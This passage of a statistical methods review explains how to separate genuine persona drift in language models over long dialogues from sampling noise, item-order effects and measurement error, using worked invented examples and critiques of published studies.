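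The shared tendency may not be the trait the questionnaire is named after. In this study, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores across all 45 questionnaires, on subjects as different as empathy and authoritarianism. Plisiecki and colleagues link this dimension partly to how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and partly to how strongly it favours socially desirable answers. A steady average may therefore measure one of these habits.

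Averaging also hides changes in individual views. If a dialogue moves the answer to one item out of 35 by a full point, the average moves by about 0.03. Testing whether a model's view on one subject has changed requires many samples of a few items, while measuring a broad trait works better with many items.

A correlation of 0.915 across 50 models also doesn't show how precisely a researcher can track one of them. The models differ widely, which raises the correlation even if each model's average varies a good deal. A drift study compares a model with itself, so it should report each model's baseline variation in scale points.

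### Item order, wording and reasoning

Tosato and colleagues measured variation on a much larger scale, with over two million answers to personality questionnaires from models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. Besides the open models, one experiment included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, with 71 items in total. They put the items in 250 random orders and, in another experiment, used 100 paraphrases of each item. They calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each item across runs.

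Even the models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the other has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. That variation is small for one run, but it is as large as many of the changes that drift studies look for.

This variation came from differences in context, not sampling noise. Except in the reasoning experiment, Tosato and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero on their own hardware, so the token choice involved almost no chance. Shuffling the items mattered only when the earlier items and answers stayed in the conversation, which makes it a carry-over effect. The 0.3 figure is therefore not a suitable noise estimate for a study that asks each item on its own fork.

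A model's answer also seems to depend on which items come before the question. In the two order-sensitive models that Sandhan and colleagues tested, answers shifted most when all the items on one trait came together. Asking all the extraversion items in a row is therefore a poor choice for in-line probes.

Paraphrasing questions can add variation even with forked probes. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, changing the wording as well as the order produced significantly more variation than changing the order alone. In the 19 smaller models, changing the wording too made no clear difference, possibly because their answers already varied so much with order that the wording added little.

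Larger models gave more consistent answers overall, but Tosato and colleagues point out that part of this may be a ceiling effect. Larger models describe themselves in more extreme and more flattering terms, and a model that already answers 5 can only vary downward. In a drift study, the same ceiling would hide any further rise in the trait. The comparison also included only four large models, which is another reason not to rely on size for consistency.

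Keeping the earlier questions and answers made the small models less consistent and the four large ones more consistent. In both groups, answers varied about as much after the items were rewritten to suit a language model, with "Is depressed, blue" becoming "Focuses on negative aspects", for instance. The instability is therefore not just a result of asking a program about human moods.

Reasoning increased the variation. OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models became less consistent at higher reasoning effort, and the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models were less consistent with reasoning than without it. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then follows it to a different answer. They ran this experiment at temperature 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. This added more randomness than in the other experiments, but the models without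 reasoning also ran at 0.6, so temperature alone can't explain the difference.

With reasoning, the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models generally assigned a higher probability to the answer they printed, even though their answers became less consistent. That probability is therefore a poor guide to how much a reasoning model's answers vary.

*PTCBENCH (2026)*, a test of how situations affect personality scores, reports minimal variation over five separate trials under neutral conditions, which seems to contradict these results. Both findings can hold if its trials repeated the same prompts, because the context would have stayed the same and trait scores average over many items. Five trials are also too few to measure variation well. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from five trials runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

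### Temperature zero

Rounding helps explain why answers from a model hosted on a company's servers can still vary at temperature zero. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, $1{,}000 + 4$ rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives $1{,}000 + 8$, which rounds to 1,010.

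A language model does a huge number of additions for each token. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of those additions, which slightly changes the scores of the possible tokens. The same token usually still scores highest, but if two are nearly tied, the top one can change, and all the later text may change with it. This has 300 chances to happen in a 300-token reply, compared with one in a one-digit answer. The company may also move requests to different hardware or update the model without notice.

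A researcher who runs an open model on her own machine can get the same answer every time by keeping the hardware, software and grouping of requests fixed, but this doesn't show that the model has a stable opinion. Suppose a model gives answer 3 a probability of 0.51 and answer 4 a probability of 0.49. At temperature zero it prints 3 in every run, with a standard deviation of zero. If one irrelevant sentence in the dialogue reverses the two probabilities, it prints 4 in every run. This looks like a full point of drift, although the average answer, weighted by probability, has moved by only 0.02.

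The statistical evidence is also weaker, for the same reason as with Choi and colleagues' ten repetitions per transcript. Twenty-five identical answers before the dialogue and 25 after it amount to two observations, not 50. In Tosato and colleagues' experiment, for example, 250 runs at temperature zero should have given nearly the same answers if the order had been fixed, but changing the order was enough to produce standard deviations above 0.3.

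*Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice questions in character were more sensitive to one of the prompt settings than to temperature, and that unstable settings could reverse the conclusions of a comparison between personas. The study measured correct answers rather than traits, so it supports the general point about prompts more than any particular figure for personality.

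Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. For most models in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, scores hardly varied between runs but were higher than the published scores of the patients being simulated. The models were not giving every persona high scores, since a control persona without an eating disorder scored near the bottom of the scale. Low variation only makes a later change easy to detect.

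The best temperature for a baseline is usually the one that users get. If researchers can't use that temperature, they can read the answer probabilities directly, or vary the wording to see how close the model is to answering differently.

### Repeating the test on another day

Psychologists usually leave days or weeks between a test and a retest. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023), whose current version includes models from 2024, gave models several questionnaires on two occasions. GPT-4 and Gemini were unstable on most of them, while Llama 3 and GPT-4o were stable on almost all. The paper suggests that models with fewer parameters may be more stable. However, the sizes of most of these commercial models are not public, and Tosato and colleagues found the opposite in open models whose sizes are known.

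A delay between measurements makes sense in research on people, whose moods and lives change, but with a hosted model it mainly gives the company time to change something. If a researcher collects baseline answers in March and late-conversation answers in April, she can't tell whether a difference comes from drift during the conversation or from a new version of the model. Mixing the two kinds of request on the same day reduces this risk.

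Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave repeated personality tests to models and people in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, and found that the models' scores varied significantly more. They conclude that a model's traits depend on its input and lack the long-term stability of human personality. However, people can remember their first answers and repeat them, while a model in a fresh chat cannot. Memory may therefore explain some of the people's greater consistency, which would bias the comparison against the models.

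### Comparisons that contain no drift

Resampling answers in an empty chat measures only how much they vary between samples. To attribute a change to a particular dialogue, researchers also need comparisons for wording, length and ordinary conversation, and evidence that their questions can detect a change.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Asks the same question many times in the same context | The difference is chance variation between answers |
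| Paraphrases | Asks the same set of rewordings early and late | The difference is peculiar to one phrasing |
| Matched filler | Replaces the dialogue with meaningless text of the same length and turn structure | Any context of that length would have the same effect |
| Unrelated dialogue | Replaces it with an equally long, meaningful conversation on another subject | Any long conversation would have the same effect |
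| Positive control | Adds something known to change the answer | A flat result means only that the question is insensitive |

Researchers need to resample answers late in the conversation as well as at the start, because the amount of noise can change. A model that gives the same answer almost every time in an empty chat may split almost evenly between answers after 50 turns, or the reverse.

Resampling answers from one saved transcript also misses random variation in the dialogue itself. If the researcher runs the same opening again, the model may write a different first reply and the conversation may develop differently. Twenty-five answers on one transcript show how that transcript affects the model, but she needs many sessions to make a claim about coding sessions in general. In *Stable Personas*, differences between conversations accounted for only 5.5% of the variance in self-reports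 and 5.7% in observers' ratings. The fall of several points in the observers' ratings of the high-intensity characters is therefore unlikely to depend on which conversations were sampled.

Matched filler is strange text that may make a model answer more warily, which would make the real dialogue's effect look larger than it is. Comparing the real dialogue with an unrelated one of the same length helps to check this. For a coding session, the unrelated dialogue could be about planning a holiday. If the model's answers shift by the same amount after both, the shift is still persona drift, because the accumulated dialogue caused it, but it isn't specific to programming.

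A positive control helps researchers avoid mistaking an insensitive question for a stable trait. If a model's answers about extraversion stay the same for 100 turns, the trait may be stable, or the model may give the same polite answer whatever happens. To check, the researcher can add an instruction to be outgoing and ask again. Instructions of this kind do change self-reports, as Han and colleagues found when they told models to be agreeable. If the score still doesn't change, the unchanging answers are not evidence of stability. A question that detects the effect of a blunt instruction could still miss a small drift, so testing a range of instructions from weak to strong would show how small a change the question can detect.

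### Controls in a study of user memory

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of using negative and positive controls together. The researchers tested whether facts that an assistant has stored about a user, such as age or disability, change its reasoning on questions where those facts are irrelevant. The 422 questions have no single right answer, and many concern careers, ethics or money. A second model assigned each step of the reasoning to one of 11 kinds of value. The researchers then compared this sequence of values with the sequence for the same assistant without any stored facts.

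The comparison lines up two sequences so that as few steps as possible disagree, then divides the number of disagreements by the length of the longer sequence. If the steps were "protective, practical, social" without the stored fact and "protective, personal, social" with it, the score is 1/3. A second measure also accounts for how often each value appears.

Even with no stored fact, two answers to the same question rarely follow exactly the same steps, so this score also has a noise floor above zero. Fang and colleagues therefore reported how far each condition's score was above that floor. Their negative control added text with no content, such as filler words, extra spaces or punctuation, and their positive control added a major life event, such as a bereavement or job loss.

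| Text added before the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Filler, spaces or punctuation | +11.3% | +2.0% |
| Major life event | +77.8% | +23.2% |

The increases were clearly statistically significant for life events but not for empty text. The second measure gave similar results. Compared with these two controls, irrelevant facts about the user changed the reasoning more than empty text did but less than a life event such as a bereavement.

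The negative control is weaker for Claude than for Qwen. Claude's 11.3% increase with empty text wasn't significant, but it is about a seventh of the increase for life events, and a larger sample might show a small real effect. An interval for the increase would be more useful here than "not significant".

The noise floor also includes errors by the labelling model. When the same model labelled identical responses twice, the labels agreed just over 80% of the time, so a good part of the apparent change in reasoning could come from labelling alone. These errors occur in every condition, including the repeats with nothing added, so comparing each condition with the floor largely removes their effect. A drift study that uses a judge model should have the judge score every repeated answer separately, because otherwise the baseline will include the tested model's noise but not the judge's.

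These controls would need changes for long dialogues, because a few spaces before a question can't serve as a control for 50 turns of text. The study also differs in that it measured reasoning about users' problems rather than a model's answers about itself.

### A second run as the noise floor

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) include the noise floor in their definition of drift. They studied what happens when a company replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's persona, memory and rules. They tested three recent open models on 96 versions of workplace scenarios, most of which included pressure to break a rule.

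The researchers ran each agent once as a baseline and again, unchanged, in a fresh session. They call the difference between the two runs the replication variance. They count a change of model as drift only if it alters the agent's compliance rate by more than this amount and the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Some model changes met both criteria and others did not. Every model had promised to comply before seeing the scenarios, so asking only about this commitment would have revealed no drift.

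The same rule would suit a study of long conversations. Researchers would collect a baseline set of answers from copies of the transcript at a given turn, then a second set from fresh copies of the same transcript. A difference between turn 0 and turn 50 would count only if it were larger than the difference between two sets from the same turn.

One repeat gives an unreliable floor, though, because two runs can agree by luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gap between two runs will be less than half its standard deviation about 38% of the time. Kang and colleagues partly guard against this by also requiring a confidence interval that excludes zero. Researchers who use forked probes can do better by repeating the second run dozens of times at each turn to see the range of differences that chance produces.

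## Separating drift from sampling noise: a worked analysis

A researcher who knows how much answers vary by chance can calculate how large a change her study could detect. In a hypothetical study, she has a model play 40 characters and holds a 50-turn dialogue with each. At turn 0 and turn 50, she makes a copy of the dialogue and, in that copy, asks the model to rate "I enjoy meeting new people" from 1 to 5 in character.

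Call the average of endlessly many answers from one context its true score. The invented figures, which she doesn't know in advance, are these:

- At turn 0, the characters' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.88.
- By turn 50, the true scores have risen by 0.25 points on average.
- The size of the change differs between dialogues, with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- Single answers scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 0.8, which makes this a noisy item.

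### How many samples and how many dialogues

Suppose she takes $k$ samples at each position and subtracts the early average from the late one. For dialogue $j$ this gives

$$D_j = \delta_j + \bar e_{j,50} - \bar e_{j,0}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the true change and the other two terms are the average sampling errors at turns 50 and 0. The three parts are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(D_j) = 0.3^2 + \frac{0.8^2}{k} + \frac{0.8^2}{k} = 0.09 + \frac{1.28}{k}$$

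Averaging over 40 dialogues divides the variance by 40, and the square root is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 1.28/k}{40}}$$

The table assumes that her estimate is exactly 0.25. The last column gives the approximate chance that a study of this size would find a significant change at the 5% level.

| Samples per position | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of detecting the drift |
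|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | −0.11 to 0.61 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.07 to 0.43 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.13 to 0.37 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 0.047 | 0.16 to 0.34 | Over 99% |

Taking five samples per dialogue instead of one halves the standard error, but further samples help less and less. They average out only the sampling variance of 1.28, while the variance of 0.09 between dialogues remains. With 40 dialogues, the standard error can't fall below 0.047, however many samples are taken from each.

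Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula of the same form for comparing two models on a set of test questions. With dialogues in place of questions, it gives the number $n$ needed to detect an average change $\delta$ four times out of five:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.09 + 1.28/k)}{\delta^2}$$

For a change of 0.25, she needs about 172 dialogues with one sample per position, 44 with five samples or 20 with 20 samples. The best mix depends on cost. If one dialogue costs $C$ to produce and one answer costs $c$, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

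$$k = \frac{0.8}{0.3}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}$$

samples per position. When a dialogue costs as much as 50 answers, that is about 19 samples. When it costs as much as four, about five samples are enough, and the rest of the money should go on more dialogues.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove the 1.28 with fewer calls, but Miller advises against it because the variation may move elsewhere. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions. In a drift study, this rounding would increase the 0.09, which extra samples cannot reduce. When the answer probabilities are available, computing the expected rating from them removes the sampling noise without this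 side effect, and one call per position then gives the standard error of 0.047.

### Why the dialogue is the unit

With 20 samples per position, the study has 800 early and 800 late answers. If the researcher pairs them off and treats the 800 differences as independent, she gets a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 1.28}{800}} \approx 0.041$$

instead of 0.062. The mistake grows with the number of samples. At 200 per position, the same calculation gives 0.013, while the correct figure is 0.049.

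Suppose individual dialogues move scores up or down, but the average change across all possible dialogues is zero. A test at the 5% level should then raise a false alarm in 5% of studies. The faulty calculation raises one in about 19% of studies with 20 samples per position, and in about 60% with 200. False alarms become more common with more samples because answers that follow the same dialogue all share that dialogue's effect on the scores.

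Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when several questions concern one text. DROP, for example, is a reading test with many questions per passage. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error for Anthropic models rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Positions within one dialogue are not independent either. Ding and colleagues weight the positions in a session equally when they summarise it, but 25 positions from one coding session are still weak evidence about other sessions.

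To calculate the standard error correctly, she computes one change score per dialogue and divides the standard deviation of the 40 scores by $\sqrt{40}$. This works even with one sample per position, and she doesn't need to know how much of the variation is noise.

She does need repeated samples to find out whether the dialogues really differ in their effects. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out for benchmarks that judge models score, a design with a single run cannot compute its own noise floor. With five samples, she can estimate the noise from the scatter within each position and subtract it from the variance of the change scores:

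$$0.346 - \frac{2 \times 0.64}{5} = 0.09$$

Even so, 40 dialogues give only a rough answer. The estimate of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.08 with five samples and 0.035 with 20, so a study with five samples could easily miss the differences between dialogues.

The same paper's main result is that adding test items does not reduce errors that come from the judge. A drift study that uses one judge model to score answers to open-ended questions has the same problem. If the judge is harsher on the style that models adopt late in a dialogue, more samples or dialogues will not remove the error, and the researcher would have to add other judges.

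### Measures that cannot be negative

Some studies report how far answers moved without recording the direction. If nothing has changed, signed differences average out to zero, but absolute differences do not. For normally distributed noise, the expected absolute difference between the two averages is

$$E|D| = \frac{2 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{\pi k}}$$

which is 0.90 points for one sample and 0.40 for five. The table compares this with the invented study, in which the true scores do change.

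| Samples per position | Average absolute difference, no true change | Average absolute difference, with the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

When a researcher takes one sample per position, nearly all of a reported average shift of 0.96 points on a five-point scale is noise, even though it looks like a large effect. Two studies of the same model will also produce very different estimates of drift if one uses more samples per position than the other.

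Subtracting the no-change figure keeps noise from being counted as drift, but it underestimates real drift. It gives 0.06, 0.11 and 0.17 in the three rows, although the average absolute change in the true scores was 0.32 points. Squared differences avoid this problem because variances add. If she subtracts the noise variance from the average squared difference, she gets $0.25^2 + 0.3^2 \approx 0.15$ in every row, apart from chance error.

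Embedding distances, such as the cosine distance in *SPASM*, have the same upward bias. For vectors scaled to length 1, cosine distance is exactly half the squared distance between them, so the subtraction works here too:

$$\text{corrected drift} = \bar d_{\text{early, late}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{\text{early, early}} + \bar d_{\text{late, late}}\right)$$

Each $\bar d$ is the average cosine distance over many pairs of separately sampled answers. If early and late answers are 0.18 apart, two early answers 0.12 apart and two late answers 0.16 apart, the corrected drift is 0.04. Using only the early pairs as the noise baseline would give 0.06, which counts some of the increase in noise as a change in what the model says.

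The correction fails at temperature zero, the setting *SPASM* used to test its new labels. Two answers from the same context are then nearly identical, so the correction subtracts almost nothing. But an irrelevant change in the dialogue may still lead the model to phrase the same view differently. In that case, the distance between answers given after two unrelated dialogues is a better baseline.

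The word "drift" can cause confusion. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses it for differences in wording between repeated answers to one prompt, with no conversation in between. Those differences are sampling noise, so figures for them belong in the baseline of a study of long dialogues.

### Correlations that noise weakens

Researchers also ask whether the characters keep their order, so that the most sociable at turn 0 is still the most sociable at turn 50. Noise makes this order look less stable than it is. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the relation, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

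$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{early}}\,\rho_{\text{late}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between characters. For single answers at turn 0 it is

$$\rho_{\text{early}} = \frac{0.88^2}{0.88^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 0.55$$

If every character's true score rose by the same amount, their ranking would not change, but two rounds of single answers would still correlate at only 0.55. Plisiecki and colleagues happened to find the same correlation between answers to identical prompts. In the invented study, where some characters change more than others, the true correlation is 0.95 and the observed one is 0.53. Averaging five samples raises the reliability at turn 0 to 0.86, and averaging 20 raises it to 0.96.

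Reliability also falls if the characters become more alike during a dialogue while the noise stays the same. Halving their spread would be enough to produce the whole decline from 0.42 to 0.15 that Kovač and colleagues saw in their longer conversations.

Dividing the observed correlation between early and late answers by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast cells, estimates reliabilities from repeated measurements, and a drift study can do the same. If each character gives two separate early answers, the correlation between them across characters estimates the early reliability. Two late answers give an estimate of the late reliability in the same way.

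The corrected figure can be very unstable, though. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. With only 40 dialogues, taking enough samples to need little correction is safer than relying on the formula.

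Noise can also make the characters who started highest appear to fall the most. A character whose first answer was too high by chance will probably score lower next time. The error in the first answer is added to the starting score and subtracted from the change. In the invented data, the true change is unrelated to the starting level, but the measured change and starting score correlate at −0.46 when each score comes from a single answer. A researcher could easily mistake this for characters converging on the model's default.

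Medical researchers have encountered the same problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest pressure, a pattern that disappeared under a suitable analysis. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) discuss the problem in studies of stroke recovery in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. When two measurements are unrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the first measurement and the change is −0.71, so testing such a correlation against zero is inappropriate.

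Forked probes make this problem easy to avoid. She can use half of the turn-0 samples for the starting score and the other half to calculate the change, so the same error never enters both. To test for convergence directly, she can check whether the characters' true scores vary less at turn 50 than at turn 0.

### One model for all the answers

With two positions and equal numbers of samples, subtraction is all she needs. For more positions or missing answers, a mixed-effects model does the same job by giving each dialogue its own starting level and its own change:

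$$y_{jtr} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_t + u_j + v_j x_t + \varepsilon_{jtr}$$

Here $y_{jtr}$ is answer number $r$ in dialogue $j$ at turn $t$, and $x_t$ is 0 at turn 0 and 1 at turn 50. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average change (0.25 in the invented data). The term $u_j$ raises or lowers all answers in dialogue $j$, $v_j$ makes that dialogue's change larger or smaller than average, and $\varepsilon_{jtr}$ is sampling noise. Leaving out $v_j$ repeats the earlier mistake and gives a standard error of about 0.041 instead of 0.062 for 20 samples.

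The fitted model also gives more sensible estimates for single dialogues. Suppose one dialogue shows a rise of a full point, based on five samples per position. Only 26% of the variance in such change scores is real (0.09 out of 0.346), so the best estimate is

$$0.25 + 0.26 \times (1.00 - 0.25) \approx 0.45$$

This is called partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends Bayesian models that use it for test data in general, because answers are grouped by item, items by task, and tasks by subject area. In a drift study, a researcher who uses partial pooling is less likely to single out the most dramatic dialogue and report its raw score.

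Martorell and Bianchi fitted such a model to their mood ratings, with a separate level and slope for each conversation. They used the logarithm of the turn number as $x_t$, which assumes that change is fastest at the start, with 30% of the change between turns 1 and 10 happening by turn 2. This suits a quick early shift but would fit a sudden change at turn 8 badly.

For statistics without a simple formula, such as a corrected correlation, she can use a bootstrap. A program draws 40 dialogues at random from the 40 she has, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers from each, and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual answers would make the interval too narrow. Martorell and Bianchi drew whole topics because all eight of their models had discussed the same 100 topics.

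Testing many items requires another adjustment. With 20 independent items and no drift in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The strictest remedy (Bonferroni) divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five samples per position, it would cut the chance of detecting a real change of 0.25 in one of the 20 items from 77% to about 37%. Martorell and Bianchi used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

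$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040 and 0.300, it accepts the first four, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

None of these methods corrects for the limits of the scale. Suppose a character's true sociability score is 4.9 on the five-point scale, and half of the dialogues raise it by 0.5 points while the other half lower it by 0.5. The measured score can rise by only 0.1 but can fall by the full 0.5, so the measured average drops by 0.2 even though the true average hasn't changed. Before starting, she should check how many turn-0 answers lie at either end of the scale, and replace items where most of them do.

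### Showing that nothing changed

Suppose a second model's average change is 0.05, with one sample per position. The change is far from significant, but the 95% interval runs from −0.31 to 0.41, so the data are also consistent with a drift of 0.25. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which is about showing that a compressed model performs as well as the original, observes that nothing is detectable with a small enough evaluation. Similarly, a study with too few dialogues will find no significant drift whether or not the persona is stable.

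An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of stability. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting bounds in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the true change is above the upper bound and that it is below the lower bound, each at the 5% level. If she rejects both, she may call the change negligible. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the bounds.

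For the second model, with bounds of ±0.25 points, the results are:

| Samples per position | 90% interval | Inside ±0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 to 0.35 | No |
| 5 | −0.10 to 0.20 | Yes |
| 20 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Yes |

A change can be statistically significant and still negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) note in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this happens when a large study measures a tiny effect precisely. They accept that researchers will disagree about the bounds for a negligible effect, and ask authors to state and justify the ones they use.

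The choice of equivalence bounds can decide the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale and found a difference with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems counted as equivalent with bounds of ±0.25, but would not have with bounds of ±0.2. In a drift study, an analyst could base the bounds on a known effect, such as a quarter of the change produced by an explicit instruction to be outgoing.

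If the true change is zero, she would need about 132 dialogues, with 20 samples per position, to have an 80% chance of showing that the change is within ±0.1. Even then, the result would apply only to the average. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between dialogues, the score would still change by more than 0.3 points in one direction or the other in almost a third of them.

### A step, a trend or a plateau

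Measurements at turns 0 and 50 can't show how the score changed in between. The following invented paths all end 0.25 points above the start.

| Turn | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step before turn 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steady trend | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gradual plateau | 0 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference matters in longer conversations. If the trend continued, the change would reach 0.5 by turn 100, while on the other two paths it would stay at 0.25. But in the table, the trend and the plateau are never more than 0.12 points apart, only about twice the standard error of 0.062 from 20 samples per position.

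In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue that drift reaches a plateau. They did not repeat a question. At each turn, they gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared the probabilities the two assigned to the next tokens:

$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

where $q_t$ stands for the test model's probabilities and $p_t$ for GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 also had the original goal and served as the standard for a model that keeps to it.

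In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, they played customers with set goals in τ-bench, a collection of simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations. The divergence fluctuated without any sustained rise. Dongre and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium, with a restoring force that pulls the model back whenever it strays too far. To test for such a force, they fitted the line

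$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

and took a negative $b$ as evidence for it. The equilibrium is then $-a/b$. All six fitted slopes are negative:

| Model | Reminders of the goal | Slope $b$ | $R^2$ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
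| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

Comparing starting scores with changes creates the same problem. If $D_t$ is just a constant plus independent noise, the expected slope is −1 and $R^2$, the share of variance the line explains, is 0.5. The correlation is −0.71, as in Goldsmith and colleagues' example. The results for GPT-4.1 and the 70B model without reminders match these values almost exactly. Explaining them doesn't require a restoring force, because nothing suggests that the divergence ever moved away from its usual level.

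A negative slope can't even rule out unlimited growth. If the divergence rose by one unit every turn, with noise of standard deviation 4 around the line, the slope over eight turns would be about

$$b = -\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 4} = -0.8$$

where the second 4 in the denominator is the variance of the seven starting turns. Noise alone makes the slope negative, whether the underlying path is flat or rising.

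Taken literally, the slope of −2.44 contradicts the theory. It implies that each deviation from the equilibrium leads to one 1.44 times as large on the opposite side, so the swings would keep growing. The slope is more likely a result of too few data. The rank correlations printed with these fits are all values that exactly seven points can produce, so each line was probably fitted to the seven changes in a single eight-turn series.

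A more basic problem with using this measure to study drift is that two different models assign different probabilities from the first turn on, and Dongre and colleagues did not subtract this starting difference. A divergence between Llama and GPT-4.1 that stays near 15 may simply reflect that difference. If the conversation changed both models in the same way, the divergence would stay flat despite the change. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be zero in the same context. Dongre and colleagues report a value below 0.05, but their fitted equilibrium without reminders is 1.8, which suggests considerable error in the measurements.

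Other figures also conflict. The average divergence for Llama 3.1 8B without reminders is 5.8 in one table and 0.42 in another. The text describes the rank correlations as stronger than −0.7, but two of the six are −0.32 and −0.54.

The study has better evidence that reminders help than that drift levels off without them. In τ-bench, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 raised the average scores given by a judge model by 16% to 27% for all three models tested, while divergence fell by 6% to 12%. These results show that performance can recover. As for drift leveling off, the study suggests at most that its measures did not get steadily worse over eight to ten turns.

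A fixed probe question would be a more direct test. She could ask it every ten turns, subtract the turn-0 score and run an equivalence test on the late part of the dialogue. In the table of invented paths, the trend adds 0.10 points between turns 30 and 50, and the plateau adds 0.01, so bounds of ±0.05 would distinguish the two. But if true changes over those 20 turns vary between dialogues as much as they do over all 50, the test would need more than 500 dialogues with 20 samples per position. Fitting one curve to all the positions would require fewer dialogues, provided the curve has the right shape.

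### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a claim about drift:

- the number of dialogues, the samples per position and the temperature
- the average signed change in scale points, with an interval that treats each dialogue as one observation
- the variation between dialogues, separated from sampling noise
- for any distance measure, the distance between two answers from the same context, both early and late
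- for any correlation, the reliability of the scores at each position
- the number of items and positions tested, including those that showed nothing, and the correction used
- the share of answers at each end of the scale
- for a claim of no drift or of a plateau, the bounds chosen in advance and the 90% interval
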